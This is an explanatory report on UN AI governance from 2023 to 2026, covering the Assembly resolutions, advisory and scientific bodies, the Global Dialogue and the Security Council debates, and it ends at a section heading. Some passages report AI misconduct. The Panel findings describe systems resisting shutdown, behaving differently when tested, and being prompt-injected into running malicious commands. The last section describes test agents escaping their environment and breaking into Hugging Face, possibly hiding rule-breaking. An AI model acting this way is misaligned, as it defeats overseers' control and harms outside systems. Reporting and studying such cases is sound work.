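# United Nations AI governance, 2023–2026: resolutions, advisory body, scientific panel and weapons talks

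## Two General Assembly resolutions, an expert report and a digital compact, 2023–2024

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 member states, founded in 1945 to keep the peace and help governments cooperate on problems that cross borders. It began working seriously on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT brought the technology to the attention of heads of government. Since then its members have passed resolutions on AI, received expert advice on how to govern it, set up a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments, and argued about AI in war. Very little of this is binding, because of how the UN divides its powers.

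### Who can bind whom

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly approves the UN's budget, creates UN bodies and gives the Secretary-General tasks, and its decisions on these internal matters take effect. Its resolutions on what states should do about AI are recommendations, so governments can ignore them without breaking any law.

The Security Council, which has 15 members, deals with threats to peace and security. It can make decisions that bind every UN member, such as imposing sanctions. But each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the Council cannot bind the two countries that matter most for AI if either uses its veto.

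The Secretary-General, António Guterres since 2017, runs the UN's staff, the Secretariat. Guterres can convene experts, publish proposals and press governments in public, but cannot give orders to a state or a company. The specialised agencies are separate organisations, each with its own founding treaty, members and budget. For example, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards, and UNESCO works on education, science and culture. Most of what the agencies issue on AI is also voluntary.

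A treaty, unlike a General Assembly resolution, creates legal duties, but only for the states that choose to join it. Delegates adopt a text by consensus when no state objects, so they don't vote. In the General Assembly an objection only forces a vote, but in a body that decides only by consensus a single state can block a text. A recommendation adopted by consensus is still not binding, and states usually have to weaken the wording to get everyone to agree.

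### The American text and the Chinese text

The Assembly adopted two general resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. The American one is resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, not including China. When the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March, it had 123 co-sponsors, including China (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, Associated Press). The American ambassador told the Assembly that her country had worked with more than 120 others on the wording, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

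The resolution's stated purpose is to promote trustworthy AI in support of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 targets for 2030 on issues such as poverty, health and education. Most of its advice on safety is in one paragraph of 17 items. The Assembly encourages states to support pre-deployment testing of AI systems, channels for users and outsiders to report flaws and misuse, watermarks on AI-generated content, and protection of personal data. States are to do all of this "where appropriate", in line with national priorities, and through measures that also promote innovation.

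In the resolution's firmest sentence, the General Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights. Governments decide for themselves which systems those are. The preamble's list of dangers includes discrimination, damage to reliable information, accidents and malicious use, but not the possibility that people might lose control of a highly capable system. The text refers to "advanced" AI once, in an item on sharing information.

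On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, again without a vote. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support. The UN uses "capacity-building" to mean helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology. The Assembly asks richer states for training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the technology's owners free to decline.

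The US and Chinese resolutions overlap more than the two countries' rivalry would suggest. Both open their operative part with the same promise to bridge AI and other digital divides between and within countries. Both apply only to non-military AI. The US resolution includes this limit in its definition of AI systems, while the Chinese resolution states explicitly that it does not cover military development or use.

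Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary. At the same press conference, Lederer reported, Fu attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He judged the rule against the new resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The American resolution already contained almost the same words, so both governments had endorsed the phrase, but this did not resolve their dispute over chips and investment.

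Fu also wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. The Assembly agreed only to a "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation". The Chinese text has slightly more force than the American one because in it the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on the difficulties that developing countries face, due in the session that opened in September 2025. The American text has no such request, no deadline and no new body.

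### The Advisory Body and the agency it did not recommend

Guterres had meanwhile sought outside advice from the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The United Nations selected its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations. They were drawn from government, companies, universities and civil society, served in a personal capacity, and had 12 months from 26 October 2023 to complete their work. The body published an interim report that December and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The final report drew on 18 thematic consultations with over 500 experts and some 250 written submissions. It represents a majority view, which no member had to endorse in full.

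The members found a "global governance deficit", with gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To assess representation, they examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), a statement by G7 ministers and the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all seven, while 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group.

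The count has become a standard argument for a UN role, though the choice of initiatives partly explains the result. Several of the seven come from groups with restricted membership, so non-members almost automatically score low. The sample also leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI and both Assembly resolutions, which practically every state has accepted. The basic complaint still holds, because most governments had no seat in the forums where others discussed the most capable systems.

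Coordination was difficult because many UN bodies each handled part of AI policy and none had a mandate for all of it. A survey of 57 UN entities drew 44 replies and found 50 documents on AI governance. Implementation was even weaker. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that compliance "often rests on voluntarism", and no global fund was large enough to help poorer countries build capacity. The body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions.

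The experts' terms of reference also required them to consider a new international agency for AI, but they did not recommend one. Their consultations had convinced them that the case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments did not much want an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals the UN could carry out within about a year.

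The political judgement rested on a technical one, that existing international agencies were imperfect models for AI. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model, countries share in the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy and in return accept guarantees against turning it into weapons. Inspectors can check compliance because nuclear energy depends on specific materials and on facilities that states largely control. AI, by contrast, is a loose family of techniques, private companies hold much of the most powerful capability, and weapons made with it can be cheap and hard to detect. The civil aviation agency was also an imperfect model, because civilian aircraft are fairly easy to tell from military ones, while general-purpose AI has no clear division between civilian and military use.

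The members said they might change their minds about an agency if faced with the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". The agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify compliance. The members also conceded that, because these systems are so fast and opaque, governments that wait for a threat to appear may act too late.

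That concession fits poorly with the recommendation. The members proposed a "watching brief" for experts and left member states to decide whether to begin a formal process. They did not say who would determine that a threshold had been crossed, or what would have to happen next. Guterres later addressed the agency question himself.

### Seven recommendations and what states made of them

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report, world leaders at the Summit of the Future in New York adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital matters annexed to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last moment to amend the Pact, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. It then adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact since the spring,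 in parallel with the experts' work, which is why so much of it matches the experts' report.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | What states put in the Compact | Later steps, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A commitment to create one | The Assembly set its terms in August 2025; a preliminary assessment came out in mid-2026 |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | A commitment to start a Global Dialogue | First full meeting in Geneva, July 2026 |
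| AI standards exchange | A call on standards bodies to work together | The ITU opened a shared database of AI standards in July 2025 |
| Capacity development network | General promises of partnership and training | Guterres invited states in July 2025 to offer centres for a network |
| Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options | Guterres was still appealing for money in February 2026 |
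| Global AI data framework | A working group on data governance in general | The group's report fell due in the Assembly session that opened in September 2026 |
| AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a plan for a wider digital office | The office opened in January 2025 |

The first two promises fared best. The ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the Compact's wording on both, along with a softer commitment to "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The UN General Assembly turned both promises into working bodies in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and the Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reported. Studying and discussing AI required little of any government. The proposals that needed money or common rules lost substance during the negotiation.

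The experts had wanted a small unit for AI alone, reporting to the Secretary-General. States instead built on the existing post of Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology to create the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers all digital policy. Its head is Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who had been technology envoy since 2022 and had earlier chaired the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Early in 2025, Guterres presented the office as a way to help developing countries use AI, according to IISD's *In a Message of Hope, UN Secretary-General Outlines Priorities for 2025*. The office coordinates and advises, and has no authority over AI developers.

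Gill's office also led the work on financing, which resulted in the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), published in July 2025. In it, Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and argued that private investors will not fund the lowest tier, where connections are poor, power is unreliable and trained people are scarce. According to the report, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

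Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI for these countries, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to lift a group of them from the bottom tier to the next within two to four years. That works out to between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, roughly the range the Advisory Body had named. Alongside the fund, he proposed a platform where existing funders could coordinate their spending and a service to match donated computing time, data and training with countries that ask for them.

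The weak point is that contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion was that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, which would yield $100 million to $500 million on a trillion dollars of transactions. The UN Secretary-General cited as an encouraging example Unitaid, a health agency that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. But that charge works because governments impose it on passengers. Vaccine bonds, another of the report's models, depend on donor countries' legally binding pledges.

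A closer comparison is the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which relies on gifts. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that private companies gave the fund a total of $83,155 between 2017 and 2024. It is hard to see why an AI fund that also relied on gifts would attract ten thousand times as much.

The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks this promise from the Compact, lists its milestone, the delivery of a report, as "completed". But Guterres was still calling for the fund at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026).

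### The agencies already at work

UNESCO's members had already adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, with principles on fairness, privacy, human oversight and the environment. The Recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO has built practical tools around it. The main one is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments use, with UNESCO's help, to review their laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Chile was the first country to complete the assessment. Its revised national AI policy, published in 2024, drew on the findings and is about the most concrete example of UN influence on national AI policy.

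UNESCO also holds a Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which met in Slovenia in 2024 and Bangkok in 2025. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, which would reduce UNESCO's reach.

The ITU approaches AI from an engineering perspective. With some 40 other UN bodies, it runs AI for Good, a platform with an annual summit where companies, researchers and officials show applications in health, farming or disaster relief. Through the platform's recent AI Skills Coalition, about 50 partners offer free or low-cost training. The ITU also writes standards, for instance on how telephone networks may use AI to manage traffic.

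The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 117 AI standards published by the main international standards bodies by mid-2024, up from 58 at the end of 2022. Companies follow such standards when customers or national laws require them. The experts also noted that the standards bodies had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency", so a product can meet one body's standard for fairness, for example, without meeting another body's definition of it.

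Two institutions in Geneva handle the UN's human rights work. The Human Rights Council, made up of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, adopts resolutions and appoints independent investigators. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights supplies research and staff. In July 2023, eight months before the American resolution in New York, the Council passed a resolution on new digital technologies that dealt largely with AI. That resolution led to a 2024 report in which the human rights office mapped UN bodies' existing recommendations on the subject and identified gaps. The reference text for companies is the 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the General Assembly encouraged them to follow in resolution 78/265.

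The UN comes closest to hard law on AI in treaties on other subjects. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI listed UN texts relevant to AI governance and marked those that bind states. All of these are treaties, or parts of treaties, on civil and political rights, racial discrimination, child labour, trade, copyright or biological weapons. A state that has joined the covenant on civil and political rights must respect privacy and the right to a fair trial whether a police officer or an algorithm makes the decision. The covenant applies to companies only through the laws each state passes, and it has no rules on how AI systems may be built.

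## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, 2025 to July 2026

The General Assembly acted on two of the Compact's promises on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created two bodies, neither with the power to make rules: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which tells governments what researchers know about AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do about it.

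### What resolution 79/325 sets up

The UN General Assembly gave the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, and do no original research. They can also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may tell governments that a safeguard works badly, but not which law to pass.

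The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people to the Assembly, which appoints them. The list must balance regions and genders, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees are ineligible. Candidates and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality. The Assembly requires only disclosure, so members can keep jobs at AI companies, and it named no one to decide when a conflict is serious enough to exclude a candidate.

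The Panel's two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which is held alongside another UN meeting, alternates between Geneva and New York, and lasts at most two days a year. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups take part. The Assembly's president appoints the Dialogue's two co-chairs, who write a summary afterwards. Because the summary is the co-chairs' own text, it does not commit any government.

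The Assembly told the Secretariat to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. It may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, before the terms of the Panel's first members end in February 2029.

### What the negotiators fought over

Developing and richer countries disagreed over how much influence governments should have on the Panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, later described the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a larger say in nominating experts and a channel through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries opposed the channel and largely won, since governments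 got no role in drafting or approving reports. The two sides agreed more easily on protecting the Panel from large technology companies.

Member states also wanted to limit the role of UN offices, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. According to Oweke, they did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Panel's secretariat, and preferred to draw on agencies across the UN. In practice that office, under Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies helped with the first report, but the three people who edited and helped draft it answered to the Panel on its content.

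The ban on military subjects became broader during the talks. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only noted that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The third draft, from June, applied the limit to the resolution itself. By the draft of 17 July, the limit covered all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and that wording survived. The Panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, even though many of the same models and chips serve civilian and military users.

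According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union emphasised scientific independence when the resolution passed. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, said its "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up on capacity-building.

### A launch and a contested appointment

The Assembly had scheduled an informal meeting to launch the Dialogue during the annual gathering of world leaders in September 2025. In a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, Guterres listed the launch among the UN's initiatives of the previous year, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The first full session was to follow in July 2026.

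The United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 member states did not vote.

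The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a strategic technology. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it considered the selection "nontransparent".

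The first of these complaints is hard to reconcile with the resolution, since a panel that may not even prescribe policy cannot regulate anybody. The complaint about selection is stronger. Guterres said the names came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office, but the Assembly had required him to publish only the criteria, not his reasons for choosing one candidate over another.

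Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia of their votes. Several close American allies, including Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea, joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel.

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

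### The preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the report a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation was still to come. Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the work.

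Members organised their findings into seven domains and concentrated on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task.

| Domain | One of the main findings |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models went from 36 per cent correct in 2023 to about 95 per cent |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it worked because a care network already existed to treat them |
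| Economic implications | Forecasts run from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, with sharply lower wages, under full automation |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked widely used AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training made language models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
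| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | At least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, well ahead of the safety evidence |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but their users rarely measure whether they work |

The members are concerned about concentration in several domains. American sites held 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and Chinese sites held 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. So a handful of firms decide which safeguards to use and when a model is ready for release. Most governments lack the staff to check their work.

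The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites one study of AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. In that study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. On the Panel's chart, the doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. These rates multiply task length by about 3.5 and 6 a year, respectively.

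The Panel describes this in a caption as a measure of complexity, but the unit is human working time, and the tasks come from software engineering and research. A doubling on these tasks does not mean a doubling in medicine or law. The Panel infers only that, if the trend continues, agents will soon do work that takes human programmers days or weeks.

On loss of control, the members write that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is already accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may perform differently, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

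The members also give a long example from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems were finding software flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems, so the companies limited access to the models to selected organisations. The Panel also uses the case to show how much the public's safety depends on companies' decisions.

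### How firm the findings are

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, attaches graded terms such as "high confidence" or "very likely" to its main findings. The AI Panel has no such scale. Its members hedge with words like "may" and "reportedly" and mention when a claim rests on one study. They say the whole text has their "broad consensus", although no member has to endorse every point, and readers cannot tell which points members disputed.

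The panel's members list seven areas where they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is whether time saved on individual tasks adds up to growth across an economy. Another is how much AI helps people without state backing to make biological weapons. The list is useful because it covers some of the most heated public arguments about AI, and the members did not try to settle them.

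The haste is visible in other parts of the report. In the main text, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as "over 60%" of jobs, uses 1945 as the comparison year, and doesn't mention the United States. The summary also says that automated laboratories speed up materials discovery more than tenfold, while the main text says that they produce data more than ten times faster. These are small errors, but many officials will read only the summary.

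The report's central argument is that policymakers face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence before making big decisions, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. The Panel gives several reasons why evidence lags. Models quickly reach near-perfect scores on standard tests, sometimes because the answers were in their training data. Companies design most safety evaluations of their own products, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Agents are even harder to test because they take long sequences of actions and interact with other agents.

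That is a good case for not waiting for certainty, at least where a harm would be fast or hard to reverse. It does not establish which precaution a government should take or how much to spend on it. The members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and point to better tests, methods for examining the inside of models, and monitoring after release. Secretary-General Guterres went further at the launch, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

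The members do not always keep to their non-prescriptive mandate. They write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that agentic AI "demands action". These statements are general, and it is hard to write honestly about the risks without implying that someone should act. But a government that dislikes the conclusions could cite the wording as a breach of the mandate.

### Is the Panel too independent, or not independent enough?

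Oweke's main worry is that a body like the AI Panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that more of one can mean less of the other. At the IPCC, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists keep control of the assessment. This gives governments a stake in the findings. The AI Panel's members finish their report without government approval, so states can dismiss it more easily.

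The best reply is that such a process would be too slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke concedes that approval has become harder as climate politics has worsened. A text on AI agents that spent even two years in such a process would be useless by the time it was published. Governments also already have some influence over the Panel, because the Assembly appoints its members and can question the co-chairs twice a year.

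His complaint about procedure is harder to answer. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel, so they left out even the process for writing them. In February the United Kingdom urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. The preliminary report describes how often members met, but not how they resolved disputes or chose between conflicting studies. Writing and publishing rules would take little effort and would also help address concerns about the four members from technology companies, whose expertise the Panel needs but whose employers have a direct interest in what it writes.

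The closest comparison is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of general-purpose AI that Bengio also leads. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley, and its secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute. The UN Panel cites it for the evidence dilemma and for several points about testing and control, so the Panel adds little new evidence on safety. The Panel's contribution is its mandate from all UN members and its wider scope. The section on language, for example, describes how translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

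### A definition without developers

The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", inferring from inputs how to generate outputs with varying degrees of autonomy. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that this definition omits the people who build the systems. By his account, the OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy, but the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. EU legislators restored the reference to design in 2024, and the Panel has now removed it again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the Panel's wording into policy and lose sight of who is accountable.

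Salvaggio is right about the wording, but his title goes too far as a verdict on the whole report. The members blame harm on "design and deployment decisions", a line he quotes with approval, and they write that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". They also discuss the legal accountability of developers at some length. The definition is not binding. The risk is that a legislator will borrow two sentences and ignore the other 50-odd pages, as legislators do. A short phrase about who designs and deploys the systems would remove that risk.

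Salvaggio also blames the definition on Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that warnings about it work as free advertising for AI companies. They may, but whether agents break their instructions is a separate question that experiments have to answer.

### Two days in Geneva

The Panel presented its report on 6 July 2026, the first day of the Dialogue's first full session. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue. In their summary, they reported more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a post by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 people from more than 170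 countries.

Organisers had grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes: AI's opportunities and wider implications; capacity and the divides between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including whether national approaches can work together; and human rights, transparency and human oversight. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar had hoped the meeting would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

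The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue recorded four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. Participants broadly agreed that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist. They also agreed that human rights, especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout an AI system's life, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. Although safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes, none of the four points covers how to test a powerful model or keep it under control. The Panel had told the same delegates a day earlier that nobody can yet guarantee such control.

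The session also produced no commitments, common safety standards or new institution. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue had called for a global governance system, but this was the general message of the speeches, not a decision. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, advocacy groups praised the co-chairs and asked them to go further. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the groups wanted the summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The four points include none of these bans.

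International lawyers Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns doubt that even the point about human rights reflects real agreement. For *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), they read the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the developing countries' bloc, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The lawyers concluded that a rights-based approach divides states and that access to the technology is the more promising common ground.

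However, a state's failure to mention human rights is weak evidence that it opposes them. Japan has joined all seven outside initiatives that the Advisory Body examined, and all of these states let the 2024 American resolution, with its human rights language, pass without a vote. Uruguay mentioned rights in its own statement but belongs to the bloc that left them out, which suggests that a joint text for 134 countries omits whatever any member finds awkward. The lawyers' evidence fits a difference in priorities better than a rejection of rights, but the difference still matters because negotiators spend their effort on what their governments put first.

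The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel, which followed its July report with a brief on AI agents in September 2026, is due to deliver its next annual report in time for the session. The Assembly has instructed the co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Compact. This is a harder task than the first session's, because governments will have to negotiate the wording, which they could leave to the co-chairs at the first session in Geneva.

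## The Security Council, frontier AI and proposals for an international agency, 2023–2026

Unlike the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the Security Council can deal with military AI and bind governments, if nine members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes. It discussed AI at five main meetings between July 2023 and November 2026, but none produced a resolution.

### The first three meetings

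Britain called the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, when it held the rotating presidency, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the members. China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026). Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

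US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second meeting, on 19 December 2024, which the UN listed as a "signature event" of the US presidency. Blinken talked about new medicines and better disaster forecasts, but also about hackers and repressive governments, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reported that the ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to a small number of countries deciding how the world governs AI. Fu also criticized "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", presumably meaning American limits on chip exports.

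South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025, an open debate in which states outside the Council could also speak. Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told members that some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years if current trends continued. In the UN's transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he also argues that rival countries will need technology to verify each other's compliance, as they did for nuclear weapons. Members disagreed on whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national law, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

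The only written follow-up came from four members, a minority that could not speak for the Council. Slovenia issued a statement on AI and security on 31 December 2025 with the support of France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

### The Panel's brief on AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Scientific Panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief and published an unedited version on 21 September, two days before the Council's next meeting.

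The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident is a borderline case under this definition, because people did stop the agents. The Panel argues that this does not guarantee people will be able to stop agents in the future, especially as agents become more capable and better at hiding what they do.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, offers two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is a lapse in basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals that nobody intended, and that agents may then break safety rules on purpose and cover it up. If only the first is true, companies need better security, but if the second is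 true as well, they also need to change how they train their models, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. One incident is weak evidence for the second explanation, so the Panel also draws on wider research, and other cases add some support. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

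Bengio said in the press release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The victim's system was real, but the agents began in a developer's test.

The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control over AI agents, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that they will stay controllable. The evidence probably supports no stronger conclusion, though this gives diplomats no probability to work with. The members also suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a local failure could spread across borders. Collective security is the Security Council's responsibility, so the Panel, which is not allowed to prescribe policy, came close to telling the Council that AI safety falls within its remit.

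### What four briefers asked for

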